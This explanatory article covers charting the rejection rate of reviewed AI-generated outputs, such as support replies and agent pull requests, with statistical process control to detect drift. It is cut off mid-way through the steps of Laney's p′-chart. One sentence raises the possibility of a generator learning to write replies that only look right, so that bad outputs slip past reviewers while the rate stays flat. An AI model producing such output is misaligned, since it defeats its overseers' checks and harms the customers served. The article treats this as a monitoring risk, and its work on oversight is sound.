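# Using rejected AI outputs as a statistical early warning of drift

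## What a rejection rate measures

Companies that use a generative AI model usually check at least some of its output. A support team reads the replies a model drafts for customers, a programmer reads a model's code before using it, and a second model often does a first pass of the checking. Each check ends in a decision to accept or reject, which goes into a log. Tracking the share of rejections over time, with the statistical methods factories use to monitor production lines, can give early warning that the model is getting worse at its job.

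The *generator* is the deployed model plus its prompts, tools and serving software. A change to any of these can change the output. The *reviewer* is the person, model or fixed rule that accepts or rejects an output. The *rejection rate*, written r, is the number of rejected outputs divided by the number of reviewed outputs in a period such as a day. Many reviewers also record a *reason code*, a category such as factual error or wrong tone.

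Suppose a model drafts replies to customer-support requests. Every day, reviewers read 400 randomly chosen drafts and reject about 20, or 5%. One day they reject 27. The generator may have changed, or the increase may be due to chance. With a steady 5% rejection rate, reviewers would reject 27 or more drafts on about one day in fourteen.

The team wants to detect *drift*, a lasting change in how well the generator does its task. Drift can come from the model itself, the document collection it searches, its tools, the user feedback loop or the policy on what it should refuse (Xie, 2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*). The machine-learning literature often uses the word more broadly, for any change in the data that reach a model. For a support team, that broader sense conflates a generator that has got worse with one that is getting harder requests.

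### Chance and assignable causes

Walter Shewhart studied variation in telephone parts at Bell Telephone Laboratories. His *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) begins with the example of a person writing the letter a repeatedly in pencil, trying to make every copy the same. The copies still differ because the paper is uneven, the lead varies and the surroundings affect the writing, but they stay within a range that distinguishes them from another person's. Shewhart called the many small unknown influences behind such variation *chance causes*. When these causes form a stable system, past results can be used to predict, within limits, how future results will vary. Shewhart called such a process *controlled*.

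Other variation has an *assignable cause*, one that somebody can find and remove, such as a bad batch of material or, in the support example, a prompt edit that makes the model stop applying the refund policy. Later writers mostly use the terms in W. Edwards Deming's *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), *common causes* for the first kind of variation and *special causes* for the second.

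"Controlled" means that the rejection rate is steady, not that it is low. A generator with a steady rejection rate of 30% is as controlled as one with a steady rate of 5%.

A *control chart* helps a team make this distinction. It plots a statistic over time, here the daily rejection rate, with limits that a stable process rarely crosses. The team sets the limits using data from a *baseline period* of stable operation. If a point falls outside the limits, the team looks for an assignable cause. It leaves the process alone as long as the points stay inside and form no unusual pattern. Wider limits produce fewer false alarms but slow detection. Practitioners measure this trade-off by the average run length, which is the average number of periods before the chart signals.

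Shewhart's first example is a chart of rejections, showing the monthly fraction of defective items for two kinds of telephone apparatus over a year. Type A reached 3.01% in May and 2.80% in October, against an average of 1.09%, and both months fell outside the limits. Type B reached 3.03% in February, against an average of 0.95%, but stayed inside the limits. The results differ mostly because inspectors looked at 498 items of type A in May but only 99 of type B in February, when three defective items were enough to produce the 3.03%. The same rejection rate can therefore be a reason to investigate in one record but not in another.

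No theorem guarantees that a point outside the limits has a findable cause. Shewhart acknowledged this and relied on experience instead. For about thirty kinds of telephone part, engineers traced the causes behind out-of-limit months, and the average share of defectives fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in late 1926. The drop is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and other improvements in the same years could have contributed. Shewhart also warned against expecting the criteria to be infallible.

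Pass-or-fail data goes on an *attribute* chart, and the type used for the fraction rejected is the p-chart. In its shop handbook, Western Electric, the telephone system's manufacturing arm, recommends p-charts for, among other things, jobs where proper measurements would cost too much. Support replies fit that description well, because no gauge can measure the quality of a paragraph, but someone can still accept or reject it. The chart only provides information, and Chang and Ghafariasl (2025) point out in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* that the people who run the process still have to restore it.

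### The arithmetic behind the rate

A rejection is a reviewer's opinion of an output, so the rate depends on both the outputs and the reviewer. Three quantities describe the dependence:

- The *defect rate*, π, is the share of outputs that are really bad, whether or not the reviewer notices.
- The *catch rate*, s, is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects.
- The *false rejection rate*, f, is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects.

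Calling an output "really bad" requires a standard. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, divides quality control into specifying what is wanted, producing it, and inspecting the product against the specification. If the support team has never decided whether a correct but curt reply is acceptable, π has no definite value, and two honest reviewers can disagree about such replies indefinitely.

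Given a standard, every output is either bad, with share π, or good, with share 1 − π. The reviewer rejects a fraction s of the bad ones, which contributes πs to the rate, and a fraction f of the good ones, which contributes (1 − π)f. No other rejections exist, so

**r = πs + (1 − π)f**

This holds exactly if the three quantities are counts from a single batch. If they are long-run values, it gives the average around which the daily rate varies.

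In the support example, suppose 4% of replies are bad, and the reviewer rejects 80% of the bad replies and 1.875% of the good ones. Then r = 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.01875 = 0.032 + 0.018 = 5%. On an average day, 16 of the 400 replies are bad. The reviewer rejects 12.8 of these and misses 3.2, and also rejects 7.2 good replies, for a total of 20 rejections in the log. So more than a third of the rejections are mistakes, and the 5% rejection rate is close to the 4% defect rate partly by luck.

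Collecting the terms in π gives r = f + π(s − f). Each extra percentage point of bad replies therefore raises the rejection rate by s − f, which is about 0.78 of a point here. If a reviewer rejects good and bad replies equally often, then s = f and the rejection rate gives no information about the generator. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), an experiment in which language models review and revise answers, reports the same two properties of a reviewer as recall and false-rejection rate. It also cautions that a reviewer can get high recall by rejecting indiscriminately. A high catch rate therefore means little without the false-rejection rate.

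### Four things that can move it

Suppose the daily rate goes from 5% to 6.6% and stays there. Each of the following changes, on its own, would do it.

| What changes | Working | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generator: the same requests now get bad replies 6% of the time | 0.06 × 0.80 + 0.94 × 0.01875 | 6.6% |
| Inputs: hard requests (10% bad replies) grow from a quarter to half of the total, while easy ones stay at 2% bad | π = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, then as above | 6.6% |
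| Reviewer: false rejections rise from 1.875% to 3.5% of good replies | 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.035 | 6.6% |
| Recording: the log loses 95 of the day's 380 acceptances | 20 ÷ 305 | 6.6% |

Only the change in the generator is drift. The chart would look the same in all four cases, and its control limits can't distinguish them because each is an assignable cause.

A rejection rate can rise without a fault in the system under review, as happened with automatic warnings in hospital record software. Clinicians can override these warnings, which is a kind of rejection. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 such alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection, and overrides of it rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff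 found no error in the alert's logic and no change to it over the study period. The clinic had ended universal masking at about that time, so the same rule was being applied in different circumstances. But most of the overrides came from a single site, where many of the nurses were new and considered the alert to be outside their job. Both the inputs and the reviewers seem to have contributed to the rise, and I expect such combinations to be common.

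Reviewers can change the rejection rate even when no one new joins the team. When the reviewer is a language model, rewording its prompt is enough. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had six models judge whether programs were correct, under several prompts. The models wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs with the plainest prompt and 16.0% with the fullest, about 1.5 times as many. Wrong acceptances hardly changed, going from 1.0% to 0.8%. The study that this work replicated had found much higher rates of wrong rejection, 41.9% and 60.7%, but a similar ratio. Nobody has shown that the ratio carries over to support replies, but if it did, the fuller prompt would raise f from 1.875% to about 2.8% and the rejection rate from 5% to 5.9%.

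The same work gives a small example of the recording problem. A program converts each model's answer to a yes or no, and a stricter version of it changed the measured ratio between the two prompts from 1.37 to 1.44. *CARE* (2026) describes a monitoring and training system for customer-service agents. The system gives no quality label to timeouts, missing files or failed writes, which could otherwise be logged as model failures, and it recalibrates the evaluator when a verdict is unsupported.

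Changes can also cancel each other out. If the share of bad replies doubles from 4% to 8% while the catch rate falls from 80% to about 41%, the rejection rate stays at 5%, but the number of bad replies that pass review rises from about 3 to about 19 of the 400 each day. Tired reviewers could cause this, and so could a generator that has learned to write replies that only look right.

### Why use it, and what it leaves out

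The rejection rate can mislead in many ways, but it has two merits. It takes little extra work to collect, because the reviewers are already judging the outputs. It also rests on a judgement of the output itself. Many monitoring systems track the inputs or the distribution of outputs, which a computer can do without labels. But Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a shift in a model's predictions does not by itself establish that they have become worse. For example, a support model might start writing shorter replies that serve customers better, and a reviewer who reads them can at least form a view on whether they do.

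The largest omission from the log is the bad output that the reviewer accepted, which charting rejections cannot recover. Solving the identity for the defect rate gives π = (r − f)/(s − f), but this requires values for s and f. Those have to come from an *independent audit*, a careful check of a random sample that includes accepted outputs. *CARE* counts a case as bad only after a review and a further check, and calls the result the confirmed-bad rate. Confirmation pushes f towards zero and leaves roughly πs, which still excludes the bad outputs that the reviewer missed.

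A chart also can't detect faults that were there from the start. If the generator has always misquoted one clause of the warranty, those errors are part of the baseline used to set the limits. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, found many faults in hospital alerts by reading the comments that clinicians typed when overriding them. Of 120 alert rules with at least ten comments, 62 were broken. The researchers point out that their approach can find rules that have malfunctioned since they were introduced, while methods that look for a change in how often an alert fires cannot. But how often a rule drew comments was no better than chance at identifying the faulty ones. This result compares different rules at one time, so it isn't evidence against watching a single rate for changes, but it is a good reason not to rank generators by their rejection rates.

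### How much evidence there is

The method combines well-established parts. Attribute control charts go back to the 1920s, and researchers already use control charts on machine-learning models. For example, *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) charts a running average of a model's errors, weighted toward recent ones, to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Researchers have also studied overridden hospital alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on how often clinicians override medication alerts, why they do so, and whether they are right to.

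Few published studies test the whole combination on generative models. Xie treats language model deployment as a statistical process control problem and names human corrections as a signal worth monitoring, but the article is a position paper and reports no tests. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) proposes recording experts' interactions with AI systems, including overrides, in a standard format to detect risks across many cases. The paper leaves testing its claims about detection to future studies, and its small trial shows only that the scoring model reproduces its own scores on a second run.

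Evidence is nearly as thin in the wider field. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring machine learning in production, 78 of which present an approach or a tool. Of those 78, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report tests in live use. The lack of evaluation is greatest for generative AI, where vendors' claims dominate, and human feedback gets comparatively little attention as a signal. A team that charts its rejections can therefore rely on the arithmetic and on the record of control charts elsewhere, but it will have to check its own past data to see how well the alarm works on its generator.

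## Recording review decisions so that they can be charted

If a team changes what it counts as an output, a review or a rejection, the rejection rate moves even though the generator is the same. The team therefore has to settle these definitions before the baseline period and keep to them. It should also store the details of each decision so that it can recalculate old rates if a definition has to change.

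### Outputs and rejections

In the support example, one output is one draft reply to one customer message. If the team instead counted whole conversations, and rejected any that contained a rejected draft, the rejection rate would rise whenever customers wrote back more often. For example, if each draft independently has a 5% chance of rejection, a conversation with six drafts has a 26% chance. A draft in which the model declines to help is also an output, and reviewers should judge it like any other.

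A draft that a reviewer refuses outright is clearly rejected, but a heavily edited one is harder to classify. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 919 replies at a Dutch hospital where clinicians could start from an AI draft or a blank page. They chose the blank page 390 times, which gives a rejection rate of 42%. But 302 of the 529 replies that started from the draft scored below 10% on BLEU-1, a measure of the words shared between draft and reply. If those count as rejections too, the rate is 75%. The choice of measure matters as well as the cut-off, since the same 302 replies had a median score of 58% on ROUGE-1, which also counts shared words. A team can defend several rules, but it should write one down and store the edit score as well as the decision.

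Counting every kept draft as a success may favour short, simple drafts. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a heavy focus on acceptance rate could favour large numbers of such suggestions from its coding assistant, Copilot. The company now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep.

Sometimes a reviewer opens a draft and never accepts or rejects it. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) measures a similar problem in customer chats with human agents. At one American telecoms company, 12.6% of conversations belonged to customers who had left the queue without closing the chat, and these made up 71.3% of all customers who gave up waiting. Companies usually count such customers as served, which makes the service look better than it is. A support team would make the same mistake if it logged a draft as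 accepted because nobody had pressed "reject". Undecided drafts need their own entry, "no decision", and a sudden increase in these entries is worth investigating.

### The denominator

The denominator of the rejection rate is the number of outputs that reviewers accepted or rejected. Suppose the generator writes 4,000 drafts a day, and reviewers read 400 and reject 20. If the log counts the 3,600 unread drafts as accepted, the rate is 0.5%, and it doubles to 1% when the team hires enough people to read 800 and they reject 40.

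The share of AI-written code that counts as reviewed depends on how "reviewed" is defined. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which the project's maintainers either merge or close. Several groups have studied the same 33,596 pull requests, which AI coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 39.7% of them drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, but only 24.2% received a formal review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61.4%. AI agents alone had reviewed most of the rest, and humans took part in reviewing only 5,350, or 16% of the total. A developer can read a change and merge it without comment, so nobody can tell from the log whether a pull request with no recorded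 review was read.

A human comment isn't always a verdict either. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues classed 26% of human comments on the AI-written ones as commands to a coding agent, against under 2% on the human-written ones. The log should therefore have a field for the decision, so that nobody has to infer it from activity.

### Times, people and versions

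Each record needs the time of generation, to identify which generator produced the draft, and the time of review, to identify who reviewed it and under which rules.

The record should include whether the reviewer is a person or a machine and, if a person, whether they have a stake in the output. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that AI-written pull requests are most often reviewed only by the person who started the agent. Account names aren't enough to establish who did the review, because some coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them.

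The log also needs the versions of the generator's model and prompt, and of any tools or documents it uses. For an automated reviewer, it needs the versions of the model and prompt, and for a human reviewer, the edition of the guidelines. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that estimates each day what share of views go to content that breaks the site's rules. The system stores a language model's verdicts with the versions of the model, prompt and policy used to reach them.

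Request type matters because some requests are harder than others. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 84% of the GitHub pull requests that changed documentation and 55% of those meant to make a program faster. The team should assign the type from the customer's message before anyone sees the draft, because a bad draft may make the request look hard.

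### Random and targeted review

When reviewers read a random 400 of 4,000 drafts, every draft has a one-in-ten chance of being selected. Many teams would rather spend the time on drafts that look risky. Suppose a risk score flags 400 of the 4,000, and reviewers would reject 23% of the flagged drafts and 3% of the other 3,600. The rejection rate across all 4,000 drafts would be 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%, as before. The table gives the average result of four selection rules, each with 400 reviews a day.

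| Selection rule | Flagged drafts read | Other drafts read | Rejections | Raw rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 360 | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| Half flagged | 200 | 200 | 52 | 13% | 5% |
| Mostly flagged | 300 | 100 | 72 | 18% | 5% |
| Only flagged | 400 | 0 | 92 | 23% | unknown |

Targeting finds more bad drafts for the same effort, but a team that moved from the first rule to the second would see its raw rate jump from 5% to 13% with no change in the generator. At Pinterest, targeting made rule-breaking items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy.

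To repair the rate, the team gives each reviewed draft a weight of one over its chance of selection, a method that Horvitz and Thompson (1952) set out in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. If pᵢ is the chance that draft i had of being selected, and yᵢ is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance, then

**weighted rate = Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 / pᵢ)**

Under the "half flagged" rule, a flagged draft has a 200 in 400 chance of being reviewed, so its weight is 2. Any other draft has a 200 in 3,600 chance, so its weight is 18. The 46 flagged rejections count for 92 and the 6 other rejections for 108, a total of 200. The weights of all the reviewed drafts add up to 4,000, so the estimated rejection rate is 200 ÷ 4,000, or 5%.

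The method needs each output's chance of being selected for review, so the log must record that chance at the moment of selection. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) gives an example with 4,879 documents that a language model had assessed. Each short document had a 3.84% chance of human review and each long one a 0.715% chance, which correspond to weights of about 26 and 140.

Weighting can't help if some drafts have no chance of selection, as under the "only flagged" rule. The unflagged drafts could all go bad without the chart moving. Pinterest avoids this by giving even the safest-looking item a small chance of selection. Weighting also can't correct for reviewers who judge a draft more harshly because they know it was flagged, so the team should hide the flag from them.

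Uneven weights make the rate noisier. Under the "mostly flagged" rule, each ordinary draft has a weight of 36, so rejecting one moves the day's rate by 0.9 points. The standard deviation of the daily rate is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.1 for a random sample. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, very aggressive targeting made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as moderate targeting did. For most teams, it is simplest to chart a random sample and keep targeted reviews in a separate log.

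### First attempts

When a reviewer rejects a draft, the system often writes another. Suppose 15 of the day's 20 rejected drafts pass on the second try. The rejection rate is then 5% for first attempts (20 of 400), 1.25% for final outcomes (5 of 400) and 6% for all attempts together (25 of 420). The team should chart first attempts, because more retries would lower the final rate even if the drafts were no better.

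Final outcomes can hide a lot of reviewers' work. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged AI-written pull requests. In 28 the agent had revised its code after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer had changed the code directly. These cases made up 15% of the merges overall, but 29 of 49 for GitHub Copilot and 1 of 167 for OpenAI Codex. To distinguish such cases from other merges, each record needs a request identifier and an attempt number.

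### Late decisions

Rejections often take longer than acceptances. Half of the accepted pull requests in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) were merged within 1.23 hours. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agent Devin can close its own pull requests after more than seven days of inactivity, so those rejections can't appear in the record for at least a week.

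Suppose reviewers will eventually accept 380 of a day's 400 sampled drafts and reject 20, which is the normal rejection rate of 5%. By evening they have made 90% of the acceptances but only half of the rejections, so the log holds 342 acceptances, 10 rejections and 48 pending drafts. Counting the pending drafts as accepted gives a rate of 10 ÷ 400 = 2.5%. Leaving them out gives 10 ÷ 352 = 2.8%, which is still much too low because rejections are overrepresented among the pending drafts. If the generator got worse and the eventual rejections doubled to 40, counting pending drafts as accepted would give 20 ÷ 400 = 5% that evening, the same as the normal rate.

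The safest remedy is to group drafts by the day of generation and plot each day only after a fixed wait, say three days, when nearly all the decisions are in. Drafts still pending at that point are recorded as "no decision". The wait delays every alarm by three days. A team that can't wait that long can compare today's rate after six hours with the six-hour rates of earlier days, if reviewers work at a steady speed. Grouping by the day of review avoids the wait but mixes drafts from before and after a prompt change.

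Counting pending items as failures makes the merge rate look too low. Ehsani and colleagues include open pull requests in the denominator and report a merge rate of 43% for Copilot, while Nakashima and colleagues exclude them and report 55% from almost the same number of merges.

### Reason codes

A compulsory reason field can still collect few useful reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides of medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Physicians had to choose a reason from a menu and could then type an explanation. They chose the no-reason option in 37.7% of cases and "physician approved override", which records only that an override took place, in 43.3%. Of the 13,461 typed entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "S" or "CCCC". Much of the menu was about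 who had approved or reviewed the override, but recording what was wrong with the alert would have been more useful.

The support team could start with six codes and tell reviewers to choose the first that applies:

1. Reveals private information or could cause harm
2. States a fact or policy wrongly
3. Doesn't answer the question
4. Has the wrong tone
5. No longer needed, for example because it is a duplicate
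6. Other, with a comment

With 20 rejections a day, six codes get about three each, while twenty codes would get one each, too few to chart daily. The fixed order gives each rejection one primary reason. Without it, the codes would overlap, because a bad draft often has several faults. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, the four most common kinds of edit to AI-drafted medical notes have frequencies of 40.0%, 30.3%, 27.3% and 25.9%, which add up to more than 100%. Reviewers can record any other faults in a second field.

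The fifth code is for rejections that have little to do with quality. Of 353 rejected AI-written pull requests, Peralta and colleagues attributed 35.7% to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to causes such as duplicates and inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Separating these groups removes most of the gap between Devin and Codex. Maintainers rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's, but clear agent failures accounted for only 24% of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's. The failure rates are therefore about 11% for Devin and 14% for Codex, or about 25% and 24% if every unexplained rejection was also a failure.

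Somebody has to read the "other" comments, every week if possible, because new kinds of failure will appear there first. Nakashima and colleagues began with a published list of reasons and had to add four, including one for pull requests opened only to try out an agent. A new code takes cases from old ones, so each decision should be stored with the list's version number. Otherwise, a fall in "wrong fact" rejections might mean only that the team had added an "outdated policy" code.

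The coding rules also affect how many rejections seem to have no reason. Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason for 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests, about twice the share that Peralta and colleagues found. The two studies used different samples, but they also used different rules. Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the review discussion, while Peralta and colleagues also accepted failed automatic tests. Missing reasons are not limited to AI-written code, since 62.4% of the rejected human-written pull requests also had no stated reason.

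Finally, the team should measure whether two reviewers give the same rejection the same code. Raw agreement is too generous, because reviewers who both use one code most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, two researchers classified cases using five categories from earlier work and others they added themselves. They agreed on 68.5% of cases, but kappa was only 0.49, which implies that they would have agreed on about 39% by chance.

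Better definitions can greatly improve agreement between reviewers. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, two researchers coded 50 rejections and reached a kappa of 0.55. They then discussed every disagreement, revised the categories and coded 50 more, after which kappa was 0.91. That figure covers all 100 cases, including the 50 they had already discussed, so it probably overstates agreement under the new categories. A support team can do the same exercise with about a week's rejections before the baseline period, and repeat it with fresh cases whenever the list of codes changes or a new reviewer joins.

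## Setting limits for the daily rejection rate

Once the team records decisions consistently, it can draw a p-chart of the daily rejection rate, with a centre line at the usual rate and a limit on either side. The team has to decide which days count as normal, how far out to put the limits, and when to move them.

### Choosing and cleaning the baseline

The baseline period should be recent, cover several whole weeks so that it includes weekends, and contain no known change to the generator, the reviewers or their guidelines. *What are Variables Control Charts?*, from the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, quotes Shewhart's rule of thumb that nobody should call a process stable on fewer than 25 samples. A daily chart therefore needs about a month of baseline data.

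Suppose the support team looks at 30 days with 400 reviews each and finds 618 rejections in 12,000 reviews, or 5.15%. Trial limits based on that rate run from 1.8% to 8.5%. One day, with 38 rejections (9.5%), falls outside them. The deployment log shows that the document search failed that afternoon, so the model drafted replies without seeing the company's policies. The team has since fixed the fault, so it excludes that day from the calculation. That leaves 580 rejections in 11,600 reviews, or 5%. The team recalculates the limits from that rate and checks the other 29 days against them.

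If nothing had explained the bad day, it should have stayed in the data. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, warn that removing valid data biases the estimates. A team that deletes every high day will set its centre line too low and its limits too close together, and then get false alarms. Zwetsloot and colleagues also recommend checking whether neighbouring days tend to have similar rejection rates, because that produces many misleading signals on a standard chart.

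### Calculating the limits

If every reviewed draft has the same chance p of rejection, independently of the others, the number of rejections among n drafts follows the binomial distribution. The standard deviation of the daily rate is then √(p(1 − p)/n), and the p-chart puts its limits three standard deviations from the centre:

**limits = p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)**

With p = 5% and n = 400, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 1.09 percentage points. The limits are therefore 5% ± 3.27 points, or about 1.7% and 8.3%. The chart signals when reviewers reject 34 or more of the 400 drafts, or 6 or fewer.

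The n in the formula is the number of reviews that day. If reviewers read only 250 drafts one Sunday, the limits for that day widen to 0.9% and 9.1%. A rate of 8.8% would be inside those limits but outside the limits for a day with 400 reviews.

Placing the limits at three standard deviations is a convention. Shewhart supported it with an inequality under which at most about 11% of points from a stable process fall outside the limits, whatever the distribution. The true share is usually much smaller, and the team can calculate it for a p-chart.

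### How long the chart takes to signal

If the chance of a signal is the same every day and the days are independent, the average run length in days is one divided by that chance. In a stable process with a 5% rejection rate, the binomial distribution gives a 0.207% chance of 34 or more rejections and a 0.020% chance of 6 or fewer. The total is 0.227%, so false alarms come every 441 days on average. Textbooks usually give 371 days, the figure for a normal distribution.

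The same calculation shows how quickly the chart detects a lasting rise.

| True rejection rate | Chance of a signal each day | Average run length |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (stable) | 0.23% | 441 days |
| 6% | 2.7% | 37 days |
| 7% | 14% | 7 days |
| 8% | 38% | 2.6 days |

The chart detects large rises in the rejection rate quickly and small ones slowly. The delay also varies a lot. After a rise to 6%, the chart has a 50% chance of signalling within 25 days, but a 5% chance of taking more than 108 days. Cumulative methods, which add up evidence from many days, detect rises this small faster.

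Narrower limits also speed up detection. At 2.5 standard deviations, the chart detects a rise to 6% in 11 days on average, but false alarms come every 64 days. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that most research assumes a false alarm every 200 or 370 points. They advise practitioners to choose the figure by comparing the consequences of a false alarm with those of a missed change. If checking an alarm takes an hour, a team might accept one false alarm every two months.

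Some monitoring systems do not control false alarms at all. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common method for monitoring a language model that scores outputs. The method runs a statistical test at the 5% level on the most recent data after every new observation. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A daily chart with a 5% false alarm rate per day would give a false alarm about every 20 days.

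These figures assume that the team knows p exactly, but it has only an estimate. With about 12,000 baseline reviews, the standard error of the estimate is 0.2 points. If the true rate is 5% but the baseline gives 4.8%, false alarms come every 252 days. If it gives 5.2%, they come every 580 days, and the chart takes 58 days instead of 37 to detect a rise to 6%. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, a chart generally needs an impractically large baseline to perform as though the true values were known. A calculated run length is therefore a rough guide.

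### What more reviews buy

The standard deviation of the daily rejection rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of reviews, so four times as many reviews halve the distance between the centre line and each limit.

| Reviews a day | Limits | False alarm every | Rise to 6% detected in | Rise to 7% detected in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none and 11.5% | 234 days | 60 days | 21 days |
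| 400 | 1.7% and 8.3% | 441 days | 37 days | 7 days |
| 1,600 | 3.4% and 6.6% | 410 days | 7 days | 1.4 days |

The false-alarm figures differ because rejections come in whole numbers and their distribution is lopsided, especially when n is small.

A team that can't review 1,600 outputs a day could combine four days into one point. It would then detect a rise to 6% in about 30 days instead of 37, with far fewer false alarms. But a sudden failure might not show up on the chart for four days, which is a long delay to accept for detecting small rises a week sooner.

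### Run rules

Five days in a row at 7% would look suspicious even though every point is inside the limits. *Run rules* turn such patterns into signals. The best-known set comes from Western Electric's handbook. It signals when any of these happens:

- One point is more than three standard deviations from the centre line.
- Two of three successive points are more than two standard deviations away, on the same side.
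- Four of five successive points are more than one standard deviation away, on the same side.
- Eight successive points are on the same side of the centre line.

The last rule helps because a small rise in the rejection rate makes a run of high days much more likely. At a stable 5%, 44% of days have more than 20 rejections, and the chance that eight given days in a row all do is about 0.14%. At 6%, 77% of days do, and the chance of eight in a row is about 12%.

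*Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987) gives a method for calculating average run lengths when a chart uses several rules together. The method treats the length of the current run as a state that changes from day to day. In the support example, adding the eight-in-a-row rule on the high side cuts the average time to detect a rise to 6% from 37 days to 19. False alarms on that side become more frequent, occurring every 352 days on average instead of every 483, but the faster detection seems worth it.

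According to NIST, using all four rules shortens the average interval between false alarms from 371 points to about 92. *Sense and sensibility* (Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen, 2018) used simulations of 60,000 data series to show that a signal becomes weaker evidence of a real change as the user adds rules or the series gets longer. For a ten-point series, a signal from the three-standard-deviation rule alone was 28 times as likely after a shift of two standard deviations as without one. The paper recommends choosing the rules deliberately, preferably before collecting data. Otherwise, a worried team can nearly always find a pattern that looks odd.

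The eight-in-a-row rule also depends heavily on an accurate centre line. If the baseline put the rejection rate at 4.8% when the true rate was 5%, false alarms on the high side would come every 150 days instead of every 352.

### The lower limit

A sudden fall in the rejection rate is worth investigating, even for a team looking for deterioration. It can mean that reviewers have stopped reading carefully, that rejections are missing from the log, or that the generator's errors have become harder to see. It can also mean that the generator has improved, and the team will want to know why.

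The standard lower limit is poor at detecting a fall. When p is small, the binomial distribution has a longer tail on the high side, so limits at equal distances from the centre have different false alarm rates. In the support example, the upper limit gives a false alarm every 483 days and the lower limit only about every 5,090. The chart takes 23 days on average to detect a two-point fall to 3%, but only 7 to detect a two-point rise to 7%. With a 5% rejection rate and 171 or fewer reviews a day, the formula gives a lower limit of zero or less, so the chart can't signal a fall.

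Setting the lower limit from exact probabilities fixes this. If the team signals at 8 or fewer rejections instead of 6 or fewer, it will detect a fall in the rejection rate to 3% in about 7 days. The lower limit will then give a false alarm about every 580 days, and the whole chart will give one about every 264 days instead of every 441.

### When days vary more than the formula allows

The formula assumes that p is the same every day. In practice, p varies a little, because Monday's customers ask different questions from Saturday's, or because a delivery problem produces hundreds of similar complaints. Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*. If the underlying rate has a standard deviation of τ from day to day, the variance of the plotted rate is p(1 − p)/n + τ². Reviewing more outputs reduces only the first term.

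Suppose a larger company uses an automated reviewer to judge 40,000 drafts a day and normally rejects 5% of them. The formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.109 percentage points, so the limits are 5% ± 0.33 points. If the underlying rate ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about 52% of days fall outside the limits, and the company would needlessly investigate about every other day.

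The same variation does much less harm with 400 reviews a day, because sampling error is a larger source of variation. It increases the standard deviation of the daily rate from 1.09 to 1.20 percentage points, so false alarms would come about every 190 days instead of every 441, a difference a team might not notice.

David Laney, a statistician and quality engineer, published a correction in 2002. As Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, explains, the idea is to measure the variation between days instead of assuming it. The resulting *p′-chart* (pronounced "p prime") takes five steps, here with 40,000 reviews a day:

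1. Convert each baseline day's rate into a z-score: z = (rate − p) ÷ √(p(1 − p)/n). A day at 5.4% has a z-score of 0.4 ÷ 0.109 = 3.7, and the next day, at 4.7%, has one of −2.8.
2. Take the difference between each z-score and the one before, ignoring the sign. For these two days it is about 6.4.
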